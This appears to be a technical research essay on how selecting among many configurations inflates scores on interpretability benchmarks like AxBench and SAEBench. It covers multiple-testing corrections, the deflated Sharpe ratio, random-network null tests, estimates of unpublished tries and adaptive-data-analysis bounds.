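Li and Ji's and Galwey's estimates are too low in both cases and let through too many false positives. Cheverud's estimate is too high and barely corrects for correlation. It also depends on how the researcher divides up the tests. For 100 independent blocks of ten tests, with a correlation of 0.7 within each block, Halle and colleagues got 996 when they applied Cheverud's method to the whole matrix and 559 when they applied it to each block and added the results. With 559, the error rate was 6.9%.

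Only Order 2 kept the rate at or below 5% in every example, though it hardly reduced the count on the real markers. Numerical integration works for up to about 1,000 tests, so a researcher with 24 or even several hundred configurations has little reason to use the shortcuts. She can estimate the correlation matrix of the errors, simulate 100,000 sets of scores from it, and read both the expected maximum and α' from the simulation.

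### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Finance researchers have the same problem with backtests, which simulate how an investment strategy would have performed on past prices. They usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate that with a year of data, the best of ten worthless strategies will show an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on average. They warn that a held-out test period doesn't solve the problem if nobody counts how many strategies the researcher tried on it.

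The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for the number of tries and for returns that aren't normally distributed. It compares the winner with the score that the best of K worthless strategies would reach:

SR* = √V × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ke))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the tries, Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Z, γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant and e ≈ 2.718. The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws. The deflated ratio is then

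DSR = Z[(SR − SR*) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²)]

where SR is the winner's observed ratio, T the number of returns, s their skewness (asymmetry) and k their kurtosis (heaviness of the tails). A value above 0.95 corresponds to significance at the 5% level.

For an interpretability score, the researcher can replace the Sharpe ratio with the improvement over a known baseline, divided by the ordinary standard error. Suppose the best of the 24 configurations scores 0.637 against a baseline of 0.60. The configurations' errors correlate at 0.8, so the variance among the 24 scores is only about 0.2 squared standard errors. With K = 24 and V = 0.2, the estimated expected maximum is 0.89 standard errors, close to the exact 0.87. Subtracting 0.89 from the observed improvement of 1.85 standard errors leaves 0.96, which gives a deflated value of 0.83. A reader who believed the configuration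 was fixed in advance would skip the subtraction and calculate 0.97.

The calculation uses the nominal count, K = 24, because V already reflects the correlation. If the researcher used the effective number, 3, with V = 0.2, she would correct for the correlation twice and get an expected maximum of only 0.38 standard errors.

López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, avoid this by grouping similar strategies, then setting K to the number of groups and V to the variance across them. They turn each correlation into a distance, D_ij = √((1 − ρ_ij)/2), and group strategies that have similar distances to all the others. To choose the number of groups, they compute each strategy's silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group.

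The method can be used to choose K only when the configurations form real groups. In the example, all pairs of configurations are equally far apart, so a equals b and the silhouette score is 0 for every grouping. López de Prado and Lewis argue that real backtests form irregular families and that assuming a constant correlation, as the example does, biases the count. Configurations may well form such families when a menu mixes several SAE architectures or intervention methods.

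Both versions also assume that no strategy has any real merit. If the six sparsity levels truly differ, V includes those differences as well as noise, so the formula deducts too much. The researcher can avoid this by estimating V from resampled errors instead of the observed scores.

López de Prado and Lewis stress that K and V are properties of the research process and that nobody can estimate them from the winning strategy alone. They add that researchers often hide these numbers or never track them.

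### What the information bound adds

Russo and Zou's bound on the bias, σ√(2I), holds for any way of choosing a configuration, including several rounds of exploration guided by judgement. To derive it, suppose configuration c's average error is Δ_c on the suites where it wins. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, its mean can shift by Δ_c only if its distribution changes by at least Δ_c²/2σ² nats. The mutual information I between the selection and the scores is at least the average of these changes over all possible winners. Since the average of squares is at least the square of the average, I ≥ (bias)²/2σ², which rearranges to the bound.

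When the scores alone determine the choice, I equals the entropy of the choice, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability that configuration c wins on a new suite. In the example, every configuration wins with probability 1/24, so I = ln 24 ≈ 3.2 nats. The bound is then 2.5 standard errors, almost three times the true value of 0.87.

The correlation lowers the bound by reducing σ. The shared error averages zero whichever configuration she picks, so she can remove it before applying the bound. This leaves σ = √0.2 standard errors, and the bound falls to 1.1. The correlation doesn't reduce I, because noise alone still determines which of the 24 configurations scores highest.

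Russo and Zou also show that some randomness in the choice helps. If a researcher picks at random from the six highest scores instead of taking the top one, I falls from ln 24 to ln 4, and her bound falls from 1.1 to 0.75 standard errors.

### Which number answers which question

The same 24 configurations have now produced effective numbers from 3 to 24.

| Question or method | Effective number |
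|---|---|
| How much does the best score exaggerate? | 3 |
| How likely is at least one false positive if she tests each configuration at the 5% level? | 4 |
| How strict must each test be to keep the overall rate at 5%? | 6 (one-sided) or 7 (two-sided) |
| Li and Ji | 6.0 |
| Galwey | 9.0 |
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 9.3 |
| How much information does the choice use? | 24 |

The exaggeration depends only on the part of the error that differs between configurations, which is small. False positives also depend on the shared part, because an easy suite can lift all 24 scores over the threshold together. At a threshold of 5% per test, this happens fairly often, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 20%, equivalent to four independent tests. To bring that chance down to 5%, she needs a threshold of 0.84% per test. Correlated errors are less likely to exceed such a strict threshold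 together, so the 24 tests are then equivalent to six independent ones.

The eigenvalue formulas answer neither question exactly. They depend only on the correlation matrix, so they return the same number for every α, as Halle and colleagues point out. They were also not designed to measure exaggeration. Someone who used Nyholt's 9.3 to correct for it would deduct 1.50 standard errors from the best score instead of 0.87. For the full menu of 174,720 configurations at a correlation of 0.8, Nyholt's formula gives about 62,900 independent tries, but the exaggeration is the same as for 28.

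The number of tries also depends on what the researcher would count as a success. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) study this for Spotify experiments that compare two versions of a product. The significance level needs correcting for the number of metrics if one improved metric is enough to release the new version, but not if every metric has to pass its test. So a researcher who would announce a better SAE after an improvement on any of the eight SAEBench metrics has up to eight tries. Requiring an improvement on all eight gives her no extra chances of a false positive, but makes her more likely to miss a real improvement.

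Readers of a leaderboard mostly need the first number in the table, and they can simply deduct 0.017 from the score.

### Rerunning the whole selection

A researcher with an explicit selection rule can estimate the exaggeration without a correlation matrix. She resamples the test items, applies her rule to the resampled scores, and records how far the winner's resampled score exceeds its original score. Her estimate is the average over many resamples. It tends to be too low because noise in the original scores makes the configurations look more different than they are. In the example, it would be 0.62 standard errors instead of 0.87.

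She can also subtract each configuration's original score from its resampled score and take the largest of the 24 differences. This gives the correct 0.87 when all configurations are equally good, but a figure that is too high when some are better than others. Together the two calculations give her a reasonable range.

Resampling shows how much of a score is luck, but even a score that involves no luck can mislead if the method would do equally well on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of voxels. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random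 weights and no training. Several of its activation patterns correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations are the easier problem, since a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a random network passes on information about the words it reads, and those words really do predict sentiment. The paper therefore recommends running the whole method on B null versions of the system, such as copies with new random weights, and calculating

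p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1)

The test is valid for any number B of null versions, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a p-value of 0.05 requires B to be at least 19.

If the researcher selected her configuration by score, she has to repeat the selection in each rerun. Suppose the best of her 24 probes has an accuracy of 0.70. She trains all 24 on each of 100 random networks and keeps the best accuracy each time. If seven of these reach 0.70, p = 8/101 ≈ 0.08. If she had rerun only the winning configuration, perhaps one of the 100 would have reached 0.70, and she would have reported p = 2/101 ≈ 0.02. Like the randomisation test for specification curves, the rerun accounts for any correlation between the configurations, but it leaves out choices she made by eye.

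Shuffling the labels works in the same way but tests whether the activations contain any information about the property, and an untrained network can pass that test. For steering, the researcher could shuffle which direction goes with which concept. A random network would be of little use there because it can't produce fluent text with or without steering.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this test changed the conclusions of ordinary probing experiments. With 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies. The other layers can fail this test and still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that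 represent each word before the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers.

The choice of null version matters for the same reason. One test of whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places used null versions that kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. If the embeddings had been randomised too, the trained model's measured advantage would have included knowledge already in its embeddings, as well as what its layers added.

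### What a random network does not control for

A score can beat those of random networks and still be inflated by adaptive overfitting. Suppose each of the 24 configurations has a true accuracy of 0.60 on the trained network and the best one scores 0.617, while the best score on any of 100 random networks is 0.55. The p-value is 1/101, the smallest possible with 100 random networks, but the reported accuracy is still 0.017 too high. Scores on the random networks can't be used to estimate this excess, because their errors may differ in size and correlation from those on the trained network. The test also doesn't show whether one interpretability method is better than another, since both may beat the random networks easily.

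Comparing a result with one from a random network can't show that the network uses the information a probe finds, or that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Circuits with A alone, B alone, or both nodes all reproduce the output perfectly. A researcher could publish any of the three with the same perfect score, and all would do equally well against a random network. To tell them apart, she has to intervene on single nodes. If she forces A to 0 while X is 1, the real output stays at 1, but the circuit with A alone predicts 0.

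## How many configurations has the research community tried?

The deduction of 0.017 for the best of 24 configurations suits a researcher who works alone on a private suite. AxBench and SAEBench are public, so the top score in a ranking is the best of everything that any team has run on them and chosen to publish. Nobody keeps a record of those runs, but their number can be estimated as a product:

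queries = papers that used the suite × configurations seen per paper × multiplier for unpublished runs

The multiplier is the ratio of all runs to published ones. Papers, leaderboards and released code contain evidence only about published runs, so the multiplier has to come from fields where someone has tried to measure it.

### Hidden tries in finance and on a chatbot leaderboard

Finance researchers have spent decades looking for factors, characteristics that explain why some shares earn higher returns than others. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2015), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, found at least 316 tested factors in the academic literature. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, warn that researchers could have tried thousands more.

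To account for unpublished factors, Harvey, Liu and Zhu assumed that researchers publish all strong results, some borderline ones and no insignificant ones. They fitted a curve to the published results and extended it into the range where nothing is published. This gives roughly 1,400 tries if the tests correlate at 0.2 and roughly 3,100 if they correlate at 0.8, or about four to ten times the published number. These estimates depend on the curve's assumed shape in the unpublished range, where there are no data to check it.

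Whether a finding counts as evidence can depend on the number of unpublished tries. In Harvey and Liu's example, a trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008 if it is the only one tested, and 0.15 if it is the best of 200 independent tries. By the same formula, the p-value would be 0.22 for 316 tries and 0.67 for 1,400.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted hidden tries more directly. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Some companies could test unreleased models there and choose which scores to make public. The researchers sampled the site's match-ups, asked unlisted models who had made them, and found 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. This is a minimum, because the count leaves out any variant that never appeared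 in their sample. If all 27 had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been about 2.0 standard errors too high.

That figure is an extreme case from one company before one launch, so it would be a poor estimate of the average for a research field. The method also needs a central website, but researchers download AxBench and SAEBench and run them on their own machines, where outsiders can't sample the results.

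### What AxBench users have published

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* page also ranks 12 steering methods, with 41 scores across the four AxBench sites. It labels the steering metric a win rate, but several values exceed 1, so they are evidently the usual ratings from 0 to 2. Eight methods come from the original benchmark and account for 32 scores. Four later papers contributed the other nine scores. An earlier copy in Wu and colleagues' code repository has entries from only three of these papers, so the ranking grows slowly.

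Researchers submit their own results to the leaderboard and can leave out the bad ones. Even when a team publishes every result, the leaderboard can understate how many tries it made. Arad and colleagues published ten scores for their filtered SAEs, from five filter settings at each of two layers. The leaderboard includes only the best score for each layer, or two of the ten.

Papers outside the leaderboard add many more. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the AxBench concepts to compare 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, for 46 combinations of method and model. Wang and colleagues steered with 90 SAEs on a shortened version of the test. The table counts published steering scores in eight papers and identifies three of the papers by their method.

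| Paper | Published steering scores |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 90 |
| Yang and colleagues | 46 |
| Wu and colleagues | 32 |
| Arad and colleagues | 10 |
| RePS | 4 |
| HyperSteer | 2 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | At least 2 on the original kind of labels |
| SAELogits | 1 |
| Total | At least 187 |

The average count is 23 configurations per paper, but most of the total comes from two papers. The counts also leave out tuning. Yang and colleagues tested each adjustable method at several strengths. If they had tested all 19 of their activation-steering methods at the 14 strengths from AxBench, they would have made a total of 532 queries across the two models.

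In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues plot target efficacy against side effects over a range of steering strengths, so they don't have to choose one. But to test whether steering still works on prompts in other languages, they needed one strength per method, and they chose the one with the best average score on the full evaluation set. They acknowledge that this may introduce some optimism. Since they divide the improvement in other languages by the improvement in English, an English score inflated by chance would make a method appear to transfer slightly less well.

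It's not always clear whether a paper has used the suite. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) takes its concepts from AxBench but tests them on an older Gemma model and on Llama 2, at different layers. Concepts that are easy for one model may be easy for another, so these runs partly count as tries on the same suite. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses many of AxBench's settings but tests its own list of behaviours. Reusing the settings doesn't reuse the test items, so this paper shouldn't count towards the total.

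### An estimate for each suite

The simplest way to count queries to SAEBench is to treat each SAE evaluated as one query, although each SAE gets at least 20 scores. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated over 200 SAEs, and Wang and colleagues evaluated 90. Chanin's study of Matryoshka variants adds 108 (four variants × three seeds × nine checkpoints). These three papers account for about 400 queries.

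| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench: papers | 8 (counted) | 30 (guess) | 100 (guess) |
| AxBench: configurations per paper | 23 (counted) | 23 (guess) | 100 (guess) |
| SAEBench: papers | 3 (counted) | 30 (guess) | 100 (guess) |
| SAEBench: SAEs per paper | 133 (counted) | 40 (guess) | 133 (guess) |
| Multiplier for unpublished runs | 1 (none assumed) | 4 (guess, from finance) | 10 (guess, from finance) |
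| **AxBench: queries** | **187** | **about 2,800** | **100,000** |
| **SAEBench: queries** | **about 400** | **4,800** | **about 130,000** |

The low values are minimum counts of published work. Citation counts would be a poor basis for the other columns, because many papers cite a benchmark without running it. The central value of 40 SAEs per paper is below the counted average because a benchmark, a large grid and an audit all need unusually many SAEs. Applying the finance multiplier to interpretability is a guess. Testing a steering vector takes less computation than training an SAE, so AxBench may well have the larger share of unpublished runs.

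The high estimate for AxBench looks implausible given how many model responses it would require. A full test of one method at one site takes 70,000 responses, so 100,000 full tests would take seven billion. Researchers could come closer to 100,000 tests with small trial runs, such as the shortened test by Wang and colleagues, which needs 100 × 10 × 6 = 6,000 responses per SAE.

Choosing a method from small trial runs also inflates the published score less than choosing it from full runs. Suppose a researcher compares methods on 50 concepts and then runs the winner on all 500, including the original 50. Chance errors are about three times as large on 50 concepts as on 500, but those from the trial affect only a tenth of the final average. The published score is therefore inflated about a third as much as if she had compared the methods on all 500.

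The range in the table narrows when we convert queries to effective tries. Suppose all configurations are equally good and their errors correlate at 0.8, as in the example with 24 configurations. The best AxBench score would then be exaggerated as much as the best of five or six independent tries in the low case, 11 in the central case and 25 in the high case. With a correlation of 0.5, the numbers are about 23, 95 and 620. Nobody has published this correlation for the methods on AxBench. Two variants of the same SAE would probably have a higher correlation than an SAE and a finetuned model, so a single figure for the whole suite is only a rough guide.

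These totals apply to someone who picks the best method from the whole ranking. For a result in a single paper, the relevant queries are the team's own runs and any earlier results that influenced its choices. Failed experiments that other groups never shared don't count, because they can't have affected those choices.

### Copied defaults in a small field

A small research community makes fewer queries than the thousands of teams that use a popular image-recognition benchmark, but its members copy many of each other's settings. Many papers use Gemma-2 models, usually with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and many use layer 20. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models for every single-layer method, to match three earlier papers. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* also steers Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, citing prior work.

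When teams copy their choice of layer from earlier work, the community tries fewer configurations. If ten teams each test one new method at layer 20, they try ten configurations. If each team instead tested its method at four layers and picked one, they would try 40.

But copying can also hide tries. Suppose the first team tested four equally good layers on the suite and kept the one that scored best, and the layers' errors were independent. The team's score would be 1.03 standard errors too high on average. Later teams that copied the layer would each record a single try, but if their methods' errors at that layer correlated at 0.5 with the first team's, their scores would still be about 0.5 standard errors too high on average. Averaging the ten papers wouldn't remove this excess, because it would come from the same choice of layer in all of them.

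The scores suggest that layer 20 became standard mostly by convention. In Gemma-2-9B, eight of the nine activation-steering methods with scores at both layers did better at layer 20 than at layer 31. In Gemma-2-2B, seven of eight did worse at layer 20 than at layer 10, so researchers choosing layers by score would have picked layer 10 for that model. Layer 20 is also at different relative depths in the two models, about three quarters of the way through the smaller one and just under halfway through the larger one. The four AxBench sites have different concepts, which makes these comparisons slightly less reliable.

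A shared layer can still favour some methods over others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports the best layer for each steering method and finds little agreement among them. For one type of hallucination in Gemma-2-2B, two methods did best at layer 10 and another at layer 6. If all three had to use layer 10, the ranking would partly reflect the choice of layer. Testing on fresh items wouldn't remove this bias, because it doesn't come from noise.

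The people who build benchmarks also propose methods. Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench and ReFT-r1 in the same paper, and Wu also led the work on RePS, the third-ranked steering method. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how many independent groups have used the suite. Benchmark developers also run methods on their suite before releasing it, and outsiders don't see these early results. This is a reason to expect a larger multiplier for their papers than for a group that downloads the finished suite and runs it once, though it doesn't mean that the developers tuned their methods on the reported scores.

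### Research agents and their logs

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments themselves. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as "Portuguese" or "job postings", and asked them to find the feature that best represents each one. The agents could search an SAE with 131,072 features at layer 9 or 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They wrote their own test sentences, measured which features were active on them and compared candidates until they were ready to submit one.

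Each of the ten agents worked on every concept three times, for a total of 600 investigations. Claude Sonnet 5 tested the fewest features, averaging 13.6 per investigation, and Claude Opus 5 tested the most, averaging 80.2. Together, the agents tested about 22,000 features, far more than the 187 published steering scores in the AxBench count.

Almost none of these tests used the evaluation set, because Tan and colleagues kept it hidden until each agent had submitted its feature. The agents tuned on their own sentences, and only the 600 submissions were scored on the evaluation set. If an agent had instead seen the final score for each of 80 equally good candidates with independent errors, the best score would have been about 2.4 standard errors too high.

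More searching didn't reliably lead to better features. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after testing 32 features per investigation, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tested 67 and came sixth. Agents sometimes misread their results. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that was more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on its Portuguese translation (3.81). Tan and colleagues set no limit on the number of steps, so each agent decided how many candidates to test. If a community relies on agents, its number of tries could therefore change several-fold when it switches models.

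Unlike most human researchers, the agents left a record of what they did. Tan and colleagues kept these execution traces, which made it possible to count the features the agents tested. With similar traces from agents that develop new steering methods, researchers could replace the guessed multiplier with a measured one, at least for work done by agents.

Someone still has to turn the logs into a list of choices. *ForkSCOPE* describes software that does this for ordinary data analysis. Its test data are 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all of the same question about football referees. The agent analyses come from *Many AI analysts, one dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), and the human ones come from the 29 teams to whom Silberzahn and colleagues gave the question. The ForkSCOPE team used language models to extract every decision from the scripts, merge equivalent actions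 into options and group rival options into forks. Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst couldn't do both in one script.

The team found 317 forks with 777 options, but analysts seldom reached most of the forks. To find where analysts' choices differed substantially, the team calculated an effective number of options for each fork, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i and never reaching the fork counts as an option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 95% to 5% split gives 1.1. Seventeen forks had a value above 1.5 and were each reached by at least a quarter of analyses.

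If every fork had only two options and all combinations were possible, there would be 2³¹⁷ analyses. Seventeen independent forks with 1.5 effective options each give the equivalent of 1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985 equally common analyses. This number measures how widely analysts' choices vary, not the effective number of tries, because analysts may split evenly on a choice that hardly affects the result. In a model fitted to 36 forks, the choices predicted 29% of the variance in the agents' yes-or-no conclusions on held-out analyses, but only 8% of the variance in the size of the effect.

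The number of forks also varied, from about 281 to 317, when the team reran the grouping software on identical input. Common forks were much more stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one complete run appeared again in another. Extracting and grouping the decisions cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis, so a similar count should be affordable for interpretability papers that release their code.

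A count based on written reports would miss many decisions. In the same work, the software recovered from the text alone about 64% of the decisions in the agents' scripts and 53% of those in the human teams' scripts. An estimate for AxBench based on methods sections would probably have similar gaps. Released outputs can fill some of these gaps. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen published all their model generations, so other researchers can check which steering experiments are behind their figures.

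However, a final script doesn't contain the attempts that its writer deleted, so ForkSCOPE can count the choices that separate finished analyses but not all the queries that led to each one. To count those queries, researchers need the agents' full execution logs. Even these are incomplete if a researcher starts 20 agent sessions and keeps only the one with the best result. The log of that session would look complete, but the other 19 sessions would go unpublished. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Path Maps* that AI-generated sets of alternative analyses could make it easier to pick a desired result in this way.

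## How many tries do the overfitting bounds allow?

The central estimate for AxBench is 2,800 queries on a suite of 500 concepts. Whether that is too many depends less on the number than on how researchers arrived at the configurations. Computer scientists who study adaptive data analysis, the reuse of one dataset for questions that depend on earlier answers, have proved bounds on how far a measured score can be from the true one. These bounds allow many queries if somebody could have listed the configurations in advance, but on suites as small as those in interpretability, they guarantee almost nothing about methods invented after seeing results.

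### A menu fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher picks one configuration before seeing any test results, scores it between 0 and 1 on each of n independent test items, and reports the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average differs from the true score by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

With K configurations, the chance that at least one score misses by ε is no larger than the sum of the K separate chances, 2K·e^(−2nε²). This step, the union bound, holds however the configurations' errors are correlated. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives

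ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.05, all K scores lie within ε of their true values on at least 95% of suites. The researcher can compute all K and keep the best, or use each result to decide what to try next. The bound covers her final choice either way, because it is one of the K. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make the same point in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* about any class of analyses of limited complexity: if the sample is large enough for the whole class, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses adaptively.

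This also accounts for forking paths, since the menu includes configurations she would have run only on other data. But K then has to be the size of the menu. If she makes 20 adaptive queries from a menu of 174,720 configurations, the bound for K = 20 doesn't apply.

| Configurations on the menu | n = 2,500 | n = 500 | n = 113 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.128 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.174 | 0.83 |
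| 174,720 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.264 | Over 1 |

The four values of n correspond to the numbers of scored responses per site in AxBench, concepts per site in AxBench, datasets in sae-probes, and datasets in SAEBench's original sparse probing. A bound above 1 is useless because scores range from 0 to 1, so the error can never exceed 1.

The bound grows surprisingly slowly with the number of configurations. At n = 500, going from one configuration to 174,720 roughly doubles the bound, from 0.061 to 0.126. Keeping one configuration and cutting the suite from 500 concepts to 117 would have the same effect. Adding a choice of five SAE architectures increases the number of configurations to 873,600 but raises the bound only to 0.132.

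Solving the formula for K shows how many configurations a given tolerance allows:

K = (δ/2)·e^(2nε²)

If the researcher accepts an error of 0.1, she can choose among up to 550 configurations with 500 items and about 10²⁰ with 2,500. Even a single configuration requires 185 items, so 113 items are too few for any.

These bounds hold for any kind of noise, so they are usually larger than the expected error. For the earlier menu of 24 configurations and 600 pass-or-fail items, the bound is 0.076, while the best score was 0.017 too high on average.

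### What counts as a test item

The table doesn't show whether AxBench has 2,500 items per site or 500, and this affects the bound more than the number of configurations does. With one configuration and n = 500, the bound is 0.061, slightly worse than the 0.056 for all 174,720 configurations at n = 2,500.

The right n depends on the claim. AxBench scores five responses for each of 500 concepts. If a researcher claims only that her method steers these 500 concepts well on new instructions, n is the number of responses. If she claims that it would work on other concepts, n is the number of concepts, and each concept's score is the average of its five responses. Most readers care about the second claim, and five responses about rental services are weak evidence of how well the method handles baseball.

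The five responses per concept provide less information when their scores are more correlated. If the correlation is r, 2,500 responses are equivalent to about 2,500/(1 + 4r) independent ones for a claim about new concepts, or 833 at r = 0.5 and 500 at r = 1.

Even 500 can be too high. For the detection task, Wu and colleagues reused negative examples across concepts to save on generation costs. A strange passage among them could affect the scores of many concepts, which breaks the assumption that the items are independent.

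In sparse probing, if a researcher claims that her SAE isolates concepts well in general, the items are the five datasets, so n is 5 and the bound for a single configuration is 0.61. If she claims only that it would do well on fresh examples from those datasets, the items are the examples and n is far larger. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several sparsity levels, partly to make sure that an improvement is not statistical noise. This helps against noise from training, but n for the general claim stays at 5 because every SAE is still tested on the same datasets.

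The bound also assumes that the items are a random sample from a larger population. AxBench roughly meets this condition, since Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from published lists of SAE features. Benchmark builders usually pick datasets because they are available and well known, so it is less clear what would count as a fresh dataset of the same kind. AxBench also has only two models, both from one family, which is too few for any bound of this type to support a claim about language models in general.

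### A gap smaller than its bound

At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the difference-in-means direction (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) scored 0.120 higher than SAEs at steering, on a scale from 0 to 2. Is this gap larger than its overfitting bound?

Both methods were scored on the same 500 concepts, so we can average the differences in score across concepts. Each difference can lie between −2 and 2, a range of 4 instead of 1, and Hoeffding's bound grows in proportion to the range. For one comparison fixed in advance, the bound is 4 × 0.061 = 0.24, twice the observed gap. With the full menu, it would be 0.50.

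We can't conclude from this that the gap is due to chance, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores. It therefore has to cover the case where one method scores 2 and the other 0 on every concept, with the winner varying at random. The published averages of 0.177 for SAEs and 0.297 for difference-in-means rule this case out, since most concepts must have low scores under both methods.

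Those averages limit how much the differences between the two methods' scores can vary. If X and Y are the two scores on a concept, both lie between 0 and 2, so X² is at most 2X and Y² is at most 2Y. The average of (X − Y)² is therefore at most 2 × (0.177 + 0.297) = 0.948. This means the standard deviation of the differences is at most 0.97, and the standard error over 500 concepts is at most 0.043. The gap between the averages is at least 2.8 standard errors. An ordinary 95% margin, which assumes the average difference is roughly normally distributed, would be at most 0.085.

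Bounds that take the variance into account make the same correction without assuming normality. Bernstein's inequality, applied to K paired differences with variance V, gives

2K·exp(−nε² / (2V + 8ε/3)) = δ

which the researcher solves for ε. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound would be 0.07 for one comparison, 0.10 for 24 and 0.17 for 174,720. The gap of 0.120 would then survive a selection among 24 configurations but exceed what the bound can guarantee for the full menu. The 0.5 is an assumption. Anyone with the scores for individual concepts could replace it with an estimate, at the price of a slightly wider bound.

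*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the variance can matter. A pass-or-fail score with a true pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. In an experiment where every true rate was 0.9, a check that used the variance allowed almost 100 times as many queries on large datasets as one that ignored it. Steering scores near the bottom of the scale should also allow more queries, because their variance is low too.

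### Methods invented after seeing results

Arad and colleagues invented their output-score filter in response to the AxBench results, so nobody could have listed it as a candidate method before AxBench existed. When researchers build new methods on earlier scores, the union bound has no fixed K.

Dwork and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go. An analyst has n samples of d attributes, all of them pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, flips the negative ones and combines them all with equal weight. The true score of any such combination is 0, but on her samples it averages

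√(2/π) × √(d/n)

If the attributes are 100 SAE features unrelated to a concept and she has 500 test items, the combined score averages 0.36. If she had kept only the best of the 100 features, she would have got 0.11.

She could have fixed the first 100 queries in this example in advance. Only the last query is adaptive, and it overfits because it adds up 100 small chance effects. She made only 101 queries, but she chose the last from 2¹⁰⁰ possible queries, one for each way to choose the signs.

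The same reasoning gives a bound for the open-ended case. Suppose the researcher sees each score rounded to two decimals, so that it has 101 possible values. After k results there are at most 101^k possible histories. Each history leads to one next configuration, so she can't reach more than 101^k configurations at that point. Putting this number in place of K gives approximately

ε = √((k·ln 101 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

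When each query can depend on earlier results, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of queries, k. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows as √(k/n). For a tolerance of 0.1, the researcher may make two queries at n = 500, the second depending on the first, and 11 at n = 2,500. If she had listed her configurations in advance, she could have tried 550 and 10²⁰, respectively.

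Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare how many samples fixed and adaptive queries need for an error of α. For k fixed queries, the number is about ln(k)/α². For k adaptive queries with exact answers, it is about k/α². This can't be improved in the worst case, because an analyst who has seen about α²n exact answers from n samples can construct a query whose measured value is wrong by α.

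Whoever runs the suite can limit overfitting by adding a little random noise to every score, which hides the small fluctuations that an analyst would need to combine. Bassily and colleagues prove that about √k/α² samples are then enough, so the worst-case error grows only as k^(1/4)/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker version with α^2.5 in the denominator. They also cite a result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method that runs in a reasonable time can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries.

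These rates leave out constants, which are large. For noise with variance 1/(2n²ρ), Rogers and colleagues prove that all k answers are within

τ = √( (1/(2nδ)) × min over λ of (2ρkn − ln(1 − λ))/λ ) + (1/(2n)) × √(ln(4k/δ)/ρ)

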